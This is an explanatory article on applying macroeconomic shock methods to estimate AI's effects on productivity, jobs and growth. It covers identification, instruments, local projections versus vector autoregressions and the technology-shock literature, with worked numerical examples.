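# Macroeconomic shock analysis applied to AI: estimating effects on productivity, employment and growth

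## What economists mean by a shock, and what they measure after one

Macroeconomic shock analysis is a family of statistical methods for estimating how a disturbance affects a whole economy. Economists developed it to study interest rates, taxes, government spending, oil supply and technology. They isolate the part of a change that was unexpected and not caused by the state of the economy, then track output, jobs and prices over the following months and years. Some now use the same methods to estimate how artificial intelligence affects productivity, growth and employment.

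Economists need these methods because AI use, investment, interest rates and productivity all move together. In good years firms have the cash to buy software and build data centres, and output rises anyway. A chart of AI spending against growth could therefore look much the same whichever one causes the other.

Comparing changes in output with changes in interest rates can mislead, because central banks set rates in response to the economy. *Identification in Macroeconomics* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2017) gives the example of 2008, when the US Federal Reserve cut rates sharply as a severe downturn approached. A researcher who relied on that comparison might conclude that rate cuts shrink the economy, when falling house prices and damaged bank balance sheets were reducing output and the Federal Reserve was responding to them. With AI the error probably runs the other way. Spending on AI tends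 to rise in good times, so the same kind of comparison would overstate its effect on output.

### The problem in two equations

Let $y$ be the growth of output and $a$ the growth of AI spending, both in per cent and both measured relative to their usual pace. Suppose that

$$y = \beta a + e_y$$
$$a = \gamma y + e_a$$

The researcher wants to estimate $\beta$, which is how much extra output comes from extra AI spending. The number $\gamma$ is how much a boom raises AI spending. Everything else that moves output, such as a tax cut, goes into $e_y$, and everything else that moves AI spending, such as a technical advance that makes the systems more useful, goes into $e_a$. We assume that $e_y$ and $e_a$ are unrelated.

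A plain regression fits the best straight line through past pairs of $a$ and $y$. Solving the two equations together gives the slope of that line:

$$\frac{\beta\,\sigma_a^2 + \gamma\,\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \gamma^2\sigma_y^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances of $e_a$ and $e_y$, that is, how much each one fluctuates. Take a true effect $\beta$ of 0.1, let $\gamma$ be 2, and let the variances be equal. The slope is then 0.42, about four times the truth. Now set $\beta$ to zero, so that AI does nothing at all for output. The slope is still 0.40. More data will not help, because the formula describes what the regression settles on with unlimited data.

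The bias can also hide a real effect. Ramey (2016), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*, uses a similar system of taxes, government spending and GDP to show that a lack of correlation between spending and GDP could mean either that they are unrelated or that two large effects of opposite sign cancel out.

Economists use *identification* to mean the assumptions and data that let a researcher interpret a statistical association as the effect of one particular cause. Here, it means finding a way to separate $\beta$ from $\gamma$.

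### Shocks, instruments and impulse responses

The term $e_a$ is the shock to AI spending. A *shock* is an unexpected change in one economic force that is not a response to the rest of the economy. Ramey sets three conditions. A shock must not depend on the current or past values of the other variables in the system. It must be uncorrelated with other shocks, so that economists can tell their effects apart. It must also be either an unanticipated movement or news about a future one. News shocks matter a good deal for AI because investors and firms learn about a technology well before most of them use it.

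A shock in this sense must be a surprise, but it can be small, so the everyday phrase "AI shock" is misleading if it suggests that size matters. Even an enormous building programme is not a shock if everyone saw it coming. When several things move at once because of a deeper cause, the shock is that cause. In Ramey's example, a geopolitical event leads to a war, and both government spending and interest rates react. The event is the shock and the two policies are responses. Similarly, if cheap credit sets off a wave of data-centre building, the shock is to credit and the building is a response.

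Researchers can rarely observe a shock directly, so they look for an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. An earthquake that closes a factory making AI chips could serve as one. Suppose AI spending ends up 5 per cent lower than it would have been, and output 0.5 per cent lower. Dividing the fall in output by the fall in AI spending gives 0.1, the true $\beta$ of the example. This works even though the weaker economy itself cuts AI spending a little further, because the earthquake set off both declines and was not caused by the state of the economy.

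Stock and Watson (2018), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects in Macroeconomics Using External Instruments*, state the two requirements formally. The instrument must be correlated with the shock of interest (relevance) and uncorrelated with the other shocks (exogeneity). The earthquake is clearly relevant, but it is not exogenous if the same factory also supplied carmakers, because the researcher would then attribute the lost car production to the loss of AI. The instrument must also generally be unrelated to earlier and later shocks, at least after the researcher has controlled for past conditions. If the chosen events tend to follow recessions, for instance, the estimate will include the ordinary recovery.

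An instrument can be an imperfect measure of a shock. Stock and Watson give the example of the amount of oil that a political disruption keeps off the market, which captures only part of an oil supply shock. Treating such a measure as the shock itself generally biases the result, but using it as an instrument can avoid this bias if its errors are unrelated to the other shocks. This makes instruments useful for studying AI, where every available measure is partial.

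What the researcher wants at the end is an *impulse response*: the path of a variable after a shock, compared with the path it would have taken without it. For a shock of size one at date $t$, the response of $Y$ after $h$ periods is

$$E(Y_{t+h} \mid e_t = 1) - E(Y_{t+h} \mid e_t = 0)$$

where $E$ means the expected value. Stock and Watson describe the shock as the macroeconomist's version of a random treatment in a medical trial, and the impulse response as the effect of that treatment over time. An impulse response of 0.3 per cent after eight quarters means that output stands 0.3 per cent above where it would otherwise have been. Output may still have fallen over those two years, if something else pulled it down. The two main ways of estimating the path are local projections and vector autoregressions.

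### The outcomes: output, jobs and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across the economy. Each industry's value added is the value of what it produces minus the energy, materials and services it buys for production. When a law firm subscribes to a chatbot, the fee is output for the AI company and a cost subtracted from the law firm's output, so GDP counts it only once. GDP largely leaves out free services. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe work by Coyle and Poquiz on this gap, which covers free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services.

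Employment is the number of people in work. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. How a rise in labour productivity affects employment depends on demand. If output per hour rises by 2 per cent, total hours worked fall when sales are unchanged and stay the same when sales also grow by 2 per cent.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output not accounted for by the amounts of labour and capital used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the official US measures in a chapter of its handbook, *Office of Productivity and Technology*. It calculates TFP growth by subtracting two amounts from output growth, which are the growth of capital multiplied by capital's share of income and the growth of labour multiplied by labour's share. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 4 per cent and hours by 1 per cent, while the skills of the workforce stay the same. If capital earns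 40 per cent of income and labour 60 per cent, TFP growth is 3 − 1.6 − 0.6, or 0.8 per cent.

Labour productivity in the same example grew by 2 per cent. The other 1.2 points came from what economists call capital deepening, meaning more equipment per hour of work. The distinction matters for AI because a country that fills warehouses with servers can raise its labour productivity with no gain in TFP at all. (In the official figures a third component covers changes in workers' education and experience.)

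TFP is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain, so it is a poor measure of technology from one quarter to the next. It also reflects better management, economies of scale and shifts of resources between firms, and it moves with the business cycle. Fernald (2014) explains in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* that, in a slump, firms keep skilled staff they will need later and run their machines for fewer shifts. Output drops while measured inputs hardly change, so TFP appears to fall even though technology has not worsened.

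Fernald's correction relies on hours per worker. Effort and machine shifts are hard to observe, but firms that want more output from their existing workers and machines tend to raise both along with hours, so longer hours are a sign that effort and machine use have risen too. He applies estimates of that link for each industry and subtracts the result from raw TFP to get utilisation-adjusted TFP. The adjustment can change the sign of TFP growth. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, raw TFP rose by 1.1 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the adjusted measure fell by 0.42 per cent.

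### A higher level or faster growth

A technology can raise the level of productivity once or permanently raise its growth rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to illustrate the first case, a level effect. Productivity grew faster while the bulb spread, and growth fell back once everyone had it, but output per hour remained permanently higher.

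Suppose output per hour starts at 100 and would grow by 1.5 per cent a year without AI. In the level case, AI adds one percentage point to annual growth for three years while firms adopt it, and nothing after that. In the growth case, AI adds one percentage point every year.

| Year | Without AI | Level case | Growth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 104.6 | 107.7 | 107.7 |
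| 10 | 116.1 | 119.5 | 128.0 |
| 30 | 156.3 | 161.0 | 209.8 |

After thirty years, AI has raised output per hour by 3 per cent in the level case and by 34 per cent in the growth case. The two cases are identical for the first three years, so no statistical method could distinguish them from those years alone. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) has been widely used only since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Any claim that AI has permanently raised the growth rate therefore has to depend on an argument about what kind of technology it is.

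### What could count as the AI shock

Researchers have at least six candidates for an AI shock, because AI has no single equivalent of an interest-rate decision. Their choice determines what the study is about.

| Candidate | When it arrives | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Often years before any product | What is a new idea eventually worth? |
| Patent filing | After the invention, often before wide use | How does the economy react to signs of future technology? |
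| Model release | On a known day | What did investors or users learn, and what did they do next? |
| Fall in price | Gradually, or in jumps | How much more AI do firms buy, and what do they produce with it? |
| Adoption by a firm | At a different date in each firm | What changes inside firms that use AI? |
| Data-centre building | Before the new capacity is in use | What does the spending itself do to demand, power use and output? |

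The gaps between these dates can be long. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) traces modern generative AI to the Transformer, a design for language-processing networks published in 2017. The paper classes ChatGPT, which followed five years later, as a user interface to models that people could already reach through programming tools or a specialist website. Its release mainly changed access and public awareness. A study that dates the shock to that release measures the effect of those changes, and would miss anything that earlier users had already done.

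Baily and colleagues compare a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI training, from 2007 with a similarly priced one from 2024, and find that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 24 per cent a year for 17 years. Buyers mostly expect a decline that steady, so the price shock is only the departure from it, such as a year when the price halves.

Of the candidates, adoption and data-centre building are the furthest from true shocks, because companies choose them based on their own prospects. Adoption is also hard to measure. Baily and colleagues cite a Census Bureau estimate that about 17 per cent of US firms used AI in March 2026, and an estimate of 88 per cent from the consultancy McKinsey in November 2025. Most of the gap probably arises because the Census sample represents all firms, nearly all of them small, while McKinsey's leans heavily towards large corporations.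 If large firms adopt first, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters is partly a comparison of large firms with small ones. Inventions and patents are somewhat closer to true shocks, though research budgets also grow in booms.

The estimated effect of one shock does not automatically apply to another. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that the effect of a monetary or fiscal policy action depends on how long it lasts, whether people expected it, and how other policies respond. Similarly, an estimate based on a fall in chip prices may not apply to the arrival of a new AI model.

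### General-purpose technologies and late effects

Economists often class AI as a *general-purpose technology*, like electricity and the computer. According to Baily and colleagues, such a technology spreads widely, prompts further inventions and reorganisation around it, and keeps improving. It has one level effect after another on output per hour, which looks like faster growth while the effects keep coming. Baily and colleagues also ask whether generative AI is an invention in the method of invention, like the microscope, which makes research itself more productive. They call the evidence for both classifications suggestive. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, half of US workers had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

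Technologies of this kind have tended to raise productivity only after a delay. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an article on the history site HNN. Factories of the time stacked their floors around one big steam engine, with belts driving every machine at the same speed. The economic historian Paul David, quoted in the essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, attributed much of the delay to those buildings, which still worked and so were unprofitable to replace. The productivity gains came in the 1920s.

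Most offices can adopt AI without rebuilding, so it may spread faster than technologies that required new factory floors. But Agrawal and colleagues describe models in which managers are still slow to redesign work around a new supply of expertise, and in which physical experiments and regulatory approval hold back research however capable AI becomes.

Part of the delay also comes from how productivity is measured. When a firm assigns 5 of its 100 staff to redesigning its procedures around AI, their hours count as labour, but the national accounts record little or none of what they make as output, so measured productivity falls. Later the new procedures raise sales with no visible investment behind them, and measured productivity overshoots. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) names this pattern after its shape. After adjusting for this kind of unmeasured investment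 related to computer hardware and software, it estimates that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level. If AI follows the same course, an impulse response that stops after two or three years could show no gain, or even a loss, from a technology that later proves very productive.

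## Local projections and vector autoregressions

The two main methods for estimating impulse responses differ in how they estimate effects at distant horizons. A *local projection* uses a separate regression for each horizon, such as one for the effect after two years and another for the effect after three. A *vector autoregression* (VAR) is a single system in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables, and the researcher runs it forward to get the whole path. The two methods usually give similar answers for the first few quarters but can differ widely after that, which is when delayed gains from AI would appear.

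### One regression for each horizon

Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of output per hour in quarter $t$, multiplied by 100, so that a rise of 1 is roughly 1 per cent. Let $x_t$ be a measure of an AI shock. For each horizon $h = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ the researcher fits

$$y_{t+h} - y_{t-1} = \mu_h + \theta_h x_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} \delta_{h,\ell}'\, w_{t-\ell} + \xi_{h,t}$$

The left side is productivity growth from the quarter before the shock to $h$ quarters after it. The controls $w$ normally include the shock measure and productivity, and $p$ is the number of past quarters (lags) in the regression. The term $\mu_h$ is a constant, and $\xi_{h,t}$ is what the regression leaves unexplained. The researcher wants to estimate $\theta_h$, the change in productivity after $h$ quarters for a shock of size one. Plotting $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$ against $h$ gives the impulse response. A five-year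 response in quarterly data takes 21 regressions.

Jordà (2005), in *Estimation and Inference of Impulse Responses by Local Projections*, proposed the method with $y_{t+h}$ alone on the left side. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local Projections or VARs?* that using $y_{t+h} - y_{t-1}$ instead gives the same $\theta_h$ as long as $y_{t-1}$ is among the controls. The subtraction then changes only the coefficient on $y_{t-1}$.

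The controls affect what $\theta_h$ means, because it is the response to the part of $x_t$ that they do not predict. If $x_t$ is a true shock, nothing predicts it, and the controls mainly make the estimate more precise. But much of total AI spending is predictable a quarter earlier, so if $x_t$ is total AI spending, the "shock" is only the part that the controls do not predict.

### One system run forward

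Christopher Sims made VARs a standard tool of macroeconomics in 1980. Here $w_t$ is the full list of variables in quarter $t$, such as AI spending, productivity, employment and an interest rate, and the system is

$$w_t = c + A_1 w_{t-1} + A_2 w_{t-2} + \ldots + A_p w_{t-p} + u_t$$

Each $A_\ell$ is a matrix of coefficients that links the current quarter's values to those of $\ell$ quarters ago. The $u_t$ are the forecast errors, the part of each variable that past values do not predict.

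The simplest case has one variable and one lag. If each quarter's value is 0.8 times the previous quarter's plus a surprise, a surprise of 1 leaves 0.8 after one quarter, 0.64 after two and 0.17 after eight. The researcher estimates only the 0.8, from pairs of neighbouring quarters, and extrapolates the eight-quarter figure from it.

With more variables and lags the rule is the same. Let $C_0$ be the identity matrix, and for each later horizon compute

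$$C_h = A_1 C_{h-1} + A_2 C_{h-2} + \ldots$$

stopping after $p$ terms, or after $h$ terms if that is fewer. If $b$ lists the immediate effect of the shock on each variable, the response after $h$ quarters is $C_h b$.

Finding $b$ requires an assumption, because the forecast errors mix several shocks. A common choice is a *recursive ordering*, which lists the variables so that each can affect those below it within the same quarter but not those above it. A researcher who puts AI spending first assumes that it does not react to output or interest rates until the following quarter.

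### An effect that takes two years to arrive

Suppose firms need two years to reorganise their work around a new AI system, so that productivity growth in each quarter equals the AI shock of eight quarters earlier:

$$g_t = x_{t-8}$$

A shock of 1 then has no effect on productivity for seven quarters and raises its level by 1 per cent from the eighth quarter on.

Suppose a researcher fits a VAR to $x$ and $g$ with four lags, a conventional number for quarterly data. The equation for growth contains the shocks of the past four quarters and growth in those quarters, which came from shocks nine to twelve quarters ago. It omits the shock that matters, from eight quarters ago, and none of the included variables is correlated with that shock. As the sample grows, every estimated coefficient goes to zero, and so does every $C_h$ after $C_0$. The estimated response is zero at all horizons, and the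 error band at horizon eight is narrow around zero even though the true response there is not zero.

A local projection with the same four lags estimates the response correctly. At horizon eight the left side of the regression includes $g_{t+8}$, which equals $x_t$, so the estimated $\theta_8$ is 1. The estimates at all longer horizons are also 1.

A VAR with eight lags would also have found the effect, but the researcher has to know to include them. *Comment* (Jordà, 2025), a response to Montiel Olea and colleagues, gives the general algebra. For a single variable, the true response at horizon three is $A_1^3 + 2A_1A_2 + A_3$, while a model with one lag gives only $A_1^3$. The terms that a model with too few lags omits can be a small correction or, as in the AI example, the entire effect.

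The local projection has a drawback when productivity also moves for other reasons. Suppose those movements are three times as large as the AI shocks in a typical quarter, and we have 20 years of data. The table shows the estimates each method would converge to with unlimited data, and the approximate standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of a local projection in the 20-year sample.

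| Horizon in quarters | True effect | VAR with four lags | Local projection | Usable observations | Standard error of local projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 68 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 64 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 56 | 1.9 |

Each extra quarter of horizon removes one observation, because the last shocks in the sample have no outcome yet. The larger problem is that productivity growth over 21 quarters includes 21 quarters of unrelated movements. At horizon eight, an estimate of 1 would have a 90 per cent error band of about −0.8 to 2.8, so the researcher could not rule out that AI had no effect. Narrowing the band enough to exclude zero would take about 60 years of data.

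Generative AI has been in wide use for far less time than that. Of the sixteen quarters from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2026, only the first eight have an outcome two years later. The regression in the example has ten coefficients, and eight observations are too few to estimate them. Researchers therefore look for AI shocks in longer records, such as patents, or compare many occupations or firms at once, sometimes with local projections adapted for such comparisons.

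### Why the two methods agree with enough lags

Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2021) proved in *Local Projections and VARs Estimate the Same Impulse Responses* that, with unlimited lags and data, a local projection and a VAR give identical responses to a shock of the same size.

Both methods compare a forecast that includes the shock with one that does not, and they differ only in how they make the forecasts. A local projection forecasts productivity eight quarters ahead in one step. A VAR forecasts the next quarter, uses that forecast to produce the one after, and continues to the eighth. If the VAR has enough lags, it captures every correlation between past and future values in the data, and the chain of short forecasts ends at the same number as the single long one. Write $\tilde{x}_t$ for the part of $x_t$ that the controls do not predict. Both methods then estimate

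$$\theta_h = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y_{t+h}, \tilde{x}_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{x}_t)}$$

The proof requires that the statistical behaviour of the data does not change over time. It does not require a linear economy. If true responses bend, for instance because a large shock has less than twice the effect of one half its size, both methods estimate the same straight-line approximation. (The equivalence does fail for responses that depend on the state of the economy, as Winkler (2026), in *State-Dependent Local Projections and Vector Autoregressions*, shows.)

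Plagborg-Møller and Wolf find that, with a limited number of lags $p$, the two responses approximately agree up to horizon $p$ but not necessarily beyond it. In the AI example, both methods correctly give a response of zero for the first four quarters, but the VAR gives the wrong response at the eighth.

Both methods estimate the same quantity, so switching from one to the other cannot solve an identification problem. In the earlier example, where the true effect of AI spending on output was 0.1, a local projection gives the same biased estimate of 0.42 at horizon zero as the plain regression, and so does a VAR with AI spending ordered first. A VAR with output ordered first gives an immediate effect of zero, by assumption. Adding more lags would not correct any of these estimates.

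### Bias against variance

In samples of ordinary length, choosing between local projections and VARs involves a tradeoff between bias (how far an estimate is off on average) and variance (how much it scatters from one sample to the next). Local projections have little bias but high variance. VARs with few lags have low variance because they extrapolate from correlations a few quarters apart, which are easier to estimate, but they can be biased because the extrapolation can be wrong.

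Montiel Olea and colleagues measured both errors in simulated economies. They fitted a statistical model to 207 quarterly US data series and treated it as the truth. They then drew 400 smaller economies from it, each with five series. All effects die out in half of these economies, while some changes can be permanent in the rest. Half the economies had monetary policy shocks and half had government spending shocks. They generated 1,000 artificial samples from each economy, ran the competing methods on them and compared the estimates with the true responses.

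The local projections had low bias at every horizon. The VARs had substantial bias at intermediate horizons, and also at long horizons in the economies with permanent changes. This was partly because the Akaike information criterion, a popular automatic rule for choosing the number of lags, picked fewer than two on average. The VARs still tended to have lower mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias.

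The ranking reversed for error bands, where local projections did much better than VARs with automatically chosen lags. A 90 per cent band should contain the true response in 90 per cent of samples. In most of the simulated economies, the VAR bands contained it in less than 80 per cent of samples at every horizon beyond two quarters. Local projections did especially well when the bands came from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by generating many artificial samples.

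Very small flaws in a VAR can cause this. Let $s_{VAR}$ and $s_{LP}$ be the standard errors of the two methods, $T$ the number of observations, and $M$ the share of the variance of the VAR's errors that earlier shocks explain, which would be zero if the VAR were exactly right. In large samples the bias can be as big as

$$s_{VAR} \times \sqrt{T M} \times \sqrt{\left(\frac{s_{LP}}{s_{VAR}}\right)^2 - 1}$$

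With 100 quarters of data, an $M$ of 1 per cent and a VAR standard error 0.4 times that of the local projection, the worst-case bias is 2.29 standard errors, and a nominal 90 per cent band contains the truth less than 30 per cent of the time. Standard statistical tests would usually fail to detect misspecification this small. The ratio of 0.4 is realistic, since it is roughly the median for horizons beyond a year when Montiel Olea and colleagues re-estimate four applications from Ramey's survey, one of them on technology shocks. However, the formula gives a worst case, and the problem was milder in the typical simulated economy.

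A 2025 draft of *Local Projections or Vector Autoregressions?* discouraged VARs with few lags altogether. The published version (2026) accepts them for forecasts and point estimates of effects, but still calls for local projections or VARs with very many lags for error bands.

### Replies to the guide

Jordà's comment, published alongside the guide in 2026, endorses nearly all of its recommendations but puts more weight on avoiding bias. In one simulation, the true response turns negative after the first period and stays negative for two or three more. A one-lag autoregression fitted to 100 observations returns to zero after about two periods, with narrow error bands that would make a reader confident of the wrong shape. A local projection with one lag follows the true response closely for the first four periods, with wider bands. Jordà considers it appropriate for bands to widen with the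 horizon, since the distant future is harder to know. He also notes that economists who use instruments to estimate causal effects already accept noisier estimates in exchange for less bias.

The comment also questions whether the impulse response is always the right thing to report. A surprise rise in data-centre spending usually leads to more spending in later quarters, and output responds to all of it. Jordà suggests dividing the total response of the outcome by the total response of the variable that the shock moved. If spending rises by 1 billion dollars at first and by another 3 billion over the next two years, and output rises by 2 billion in total, the ratio is 0.5. Dividing the rise in output by the first billion alone would give 2.

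*Discussion of "Local Projections or VARs?"* (Baumeister, 2025) defends VARs, arguing that it is unfair to compare the two methods at the same number of lags. It cites a proof by Julian Ludwig that a local projection is equivalent to a series of VARs with one more lag at each horizon. In a monthly example with 12 lags and a two-year horizon, the matching VARs have between 12 and 35 lags. The local projection is therefore a larger model, which explains its lower bias and higher variance. Baumeister also reran a simulation by Montiel Olea and colleagues of how inflation responds to a cost shock, using 16, 20 and 24 quarterly lags. The VAR's error bands were now more reliable than those of local projections with the same number of lags.

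Baumeister's rule is to use at least as many lags as the longest horizon of interest. In one monetary policy example, a monthly VAR with 12 lags implied that a rise in interest rates reduces industrial production for at least eight years. When she re-estimated it with 60 lags, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero after nine months.

According to the NBER, the US research organisation that hosted the debate, the guide's authors agreed that VARs are as reliable as local projections once they have enough lags. Both sides would therefore distrust a four-lag VAR that found no effect from a technology whose effects arrive slowly, such as AI. They disagree about what to use instead. A VAR with 60 lags has too many coefficients to estimate freely, so Baumeister relies on Bayesian priors, which pull the coefficients towards values that seem plausible in advance. The usual priors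 pull the coefficients on distant lags most strongly towards zero. In the example of the two-year delay, one of those coefficients contains the whole effect of AI, so a strong prior could hide it again.

### Error bands for overlapping periods

At horizon eight, each observation in a local projection measures growth over nine quarters, eight of which it shares with the next observation. This overlap makes the errors correlated from one quarter to the next (*serial correlation*). The ordinary formula for standard errors assumes uncorrelated errors, so in 2005 Jordà recommended standard errors that allow for the overlap.

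*Local Projection Inference is Simpler* (2020) later showed that including extra lags as controls removes the need for the correction. The precision of the estimated $\theta_h$ depends on the error multiplied by the shock. If the shock is unpredictable, that product is uncorrelated over time even when the errors themselves are correlated, so researchers can use standard errors that allow only for changes in volatility. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend these standard errors, or preferably a bootstrap, because the older corrections perform poorly in short samples.

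In short samples, both local projections and vector autoregressions tend to make effects look less persistent than they are, and choosing a different standard error does not correct this bias. A formula can partly correct the bias in local projections, and Montiel Olea and colleagues advise using the formula even though it adds some variance.

### Internal and external instruments

Researchers often use an imperfect measure of an AI shock, $z$, as an instrument. In a local projection, they repeat the division from the earthquake example at each horizon, dividing the response of productivity to $z$ after $h$ quarters by the immediate response of AI spending to $z$.

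One way to use $z$ in a VAR is as an *internal instrument*. The researcher adds $z$ to the system, orders it first, and traces how the other variables respond to a surprise in it. Plagborg-Møller and Wolf show that this targets the same responses as a local projection with an instrument. It also works if $z$ contains measurement error, provided the error is unrelated to the shock.

To use $z$ as an *external instrument*, the researcher estimates the VAR without it, uses the correlation between $z$ and the forecast errors to work out $b$, and runs the system forward as usual. One advantage is that the VAR can use decades of data even if $z$ covers only recent years.

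The external approach also assumes *invertibility*, which means that the researcher could work out the shock from current and past values of the variables in the VAR. Early news about AI can easily violate this assumption. If productivity responds after eight quarters and the VAR contains only productivity, today's shock does not affect the VAR's data for two years. Today's forecast error is then unrelated to $z$, and the estimated effect is zero however many lags the VAR has. A VAR that includes $z$ and has eight lags can capture the effect. Adding share prices to the VAR might also help, since investors can react to news on the day it arrives.

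Both approaches fail if the instrument is *weak*, meaning that it barely moves AI spending. Suppose the true response of spending to $z$ is 0.5 per cent and the response of productivity is 0.05 per cent, so the correct ratio is 0.1. If sampling error lowers the estimated spending response to 0.1 per cent, the ratio rises to 0.5, whereas an estimate of 0.9 per cent lowers the ratio only to about 0.06. The usual error bands do not describe such lopsided errors well, so researchers should report how strongly $z$ predicts AI spending before they interpret the result. Montiel Olea and colleagues left weak instruments out of their simulations, though they expect such instruments to matter in practice. Their findings may therefore overstate how well local projections work with a poor measure of AI shocks.

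### Choosing a method for a question about AI

| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does an AI shock raise productivity after several years? | Local projection, or a VAR with at least as many lags as the horizon | Error bands too wide to exclude zero |
| What is the best single forecast of output over the next year? | VAR with few lags | Error bands that are too narrow |
| What follows news about AI that has not yet affected productivity? | Local projection on a measure of the news, or a VAR with that measure inside it | A weak or contaminated measure |
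| How much output does a surprise in data-centre spending bring in total? | Local projection of total output on total spending, with an instrument | Spending that responds to the boom |
| What has generative AI done to national productivity since 2022? | Neither method on national data alone; comparisons of firms or occupations can help | Too few quarters, and comparisons that miss economy-wide effects |

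## Technology shocks and news about future technology

Economists were estimating the effects of new technology long before generative AI, and researchers studying AI use their methods. They infer technology shocks from productivity, share prices or patents, and each choice requires an assumption about what else could have moved those series. In most estimates, productivity responds slowly to news of a technology, but the estimates differ on whether people work more or less in the meantime.

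### Galí's restriction

Real business cycle theorists of the 1980s argued that changes in technology caused most booms and recessions. In their models, better technology raises the return to working, so hours and output rise together. In *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999), Galí tested this prediction with a VAR of productivity and hours, assuming that only technology changes labour productivity permanently.

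Galí and Rabanal (2005), in *Technology Shocks and Aggregate Fluctuations*, set out the reasoning. Let output $Y$ depend on capital $K$, hours $N$ and technology $A$, so that $Y = F(K, AN)$ and doubling both inputs doubles output. Output per hour is then

$$\frac{Y}{N} = A \cdot F\!\left(\frac{K}{AN},\, 1\right)$$

Firms buy machines until the return on one more machine just covers its cost. If that cost is stable in the long run, the ratio $K/(AN)$ returns to the same level after a boom or a slump, so only $A$ can permanently change productivity.

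Suppose a VAR implies that productivity 1 per cent above its forecast this quarter leaves productivity 1.2 per cent higher in the distant future, while hours 1 per cent above forecast leave it 0.4 per cent lower. Writing $u_x$ and $u_n$ for the two forecast errors, the permanent change in productivity is

$$1.2\,u_x - 0.4\,u_n$$

The method assumes that only technology changes productivity in the long run. For example, if productivity is 1 per cent above forecast and hours worked are 3 per cent above, the estimated long-run effect on productivity is zero, and the researcher concludes that the quarter was an ordinary boom. If productivity is 1 per cent above forecast but hours are 1 per cent below, the researcher concludes that the quarter contains a technology shock that will eventually raise productivity by 1.6 per cent.

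Galí found that hours worked fall after a positive technology shock in the United States and in every other G7 country except Japan. Galí and Rabanal updated the US estimates to cover 1948–2002 and found that hours took more than a year to recover and output rose only a little at first. Technology shocks explained 5 per cent of the business-cycle variation in hours and 7 per cent of the variation in output. These shares are far below the estimate of the real business cycle theorist Edward Prescott, who had attributed about 75 per cent of fluctuations as a whole to technology shocks.

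The assumption fails if something other than technology permanently changes the cost of capital. For example, a lasting cut in taxes on capital income gives workers more machines and raises their productivity without any new technology. Galí and Rabanal compared two measures of US capital taxes with their estimated technology shocks and found correlations of only −0.06 and 0.12. The assumption is harder to defend for AI if research depends on economic conditions. If a credit boom pays for AI research that later raises productivity, Galí's method counts the credit boom as a technology shock.

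### The dispute over hours

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After a Technology Shock?*, kept Galí's assumption and got the opposite result. In their estimates for 1948–2001, a technology shock immediately raises hours by 0.34 per cent and output by 1.17 per cent. The results differ mainly because Christiano and colleagues used the level of hours per person in the VAR, while Galí's approach uses the growth rate. Using the level is appropriate if hours per person eventually return to a fixed average, and using the growth rate is appropriate if they can drift without returning to one.

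Standard tests could not show whether hours worked should be analysed in levels or growth rates, so the researchers compared how well each approach could explain the other's result. They generated artificial data from their levels model, in which hours rise after a technology improvement. Analysing these data in growth rates wrongly showed a fall in hours, on average about as large as the one found in the real data. Artificial data from the growth-rate model, analysed in levels, also showed a fall on average, but the results varied so much that a rise could occur by chance. The researchers put the odds at about 2 to 1 in favour of levels, and much higher after allowing for a test of instrument strength.

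Galí and Rabanal replied that this calculation gave the two models equal odds at the start, although US hours per person between 1948 and 2002 do not look like a series with a fixed average. They estimated the effect six ways, using hours per person and total hours, each in growth rates, in levels and with a curved trend removed.

| Measure of hours | Treatment | First response of hours | Share of variation in hours due to technology | Share of variation in output due to technology |
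|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | Growth rate | Fall | 5% | 7% |
| Per person | Level | Rise, not significant | 11% | 37% |
| Per person | Curved trend removed | Fall | 5% | 7% |
| Total | Growth rate | Fall | 6% | 6% |
| Total | Level | Fall | 36% | 10% |
| Total | Curved trend removed | Fall | 36% | 15% |

Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, avoided the long-run assumption by measuring technology directly. They began with TFP in each industry, removed the effects of changes in worker effort and machine use, allowed for economies of scale and market power, and added the industries up. Their measure varies about half as much as ordinary TFP. When technology improves by this measure, hours and business investment fall within the year and output hardly changes. Over the next two years, hours recover and output rises strongly.

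Their preferred explanation is that firms are slow to change prices. If a firm's price and sales stay the same, better technology lets it produce what it sells with fewer people. Later it cuts its price, sells more and hires again. They cite Marchetti and Nucci's study of Italian firms, in which better technology reduced the use of labour and other inputs only at firms that rarely changed their prices. A central bank could prevent the fall in employment by cutting interest rates quickly, but it usually recognises a technology shock late.

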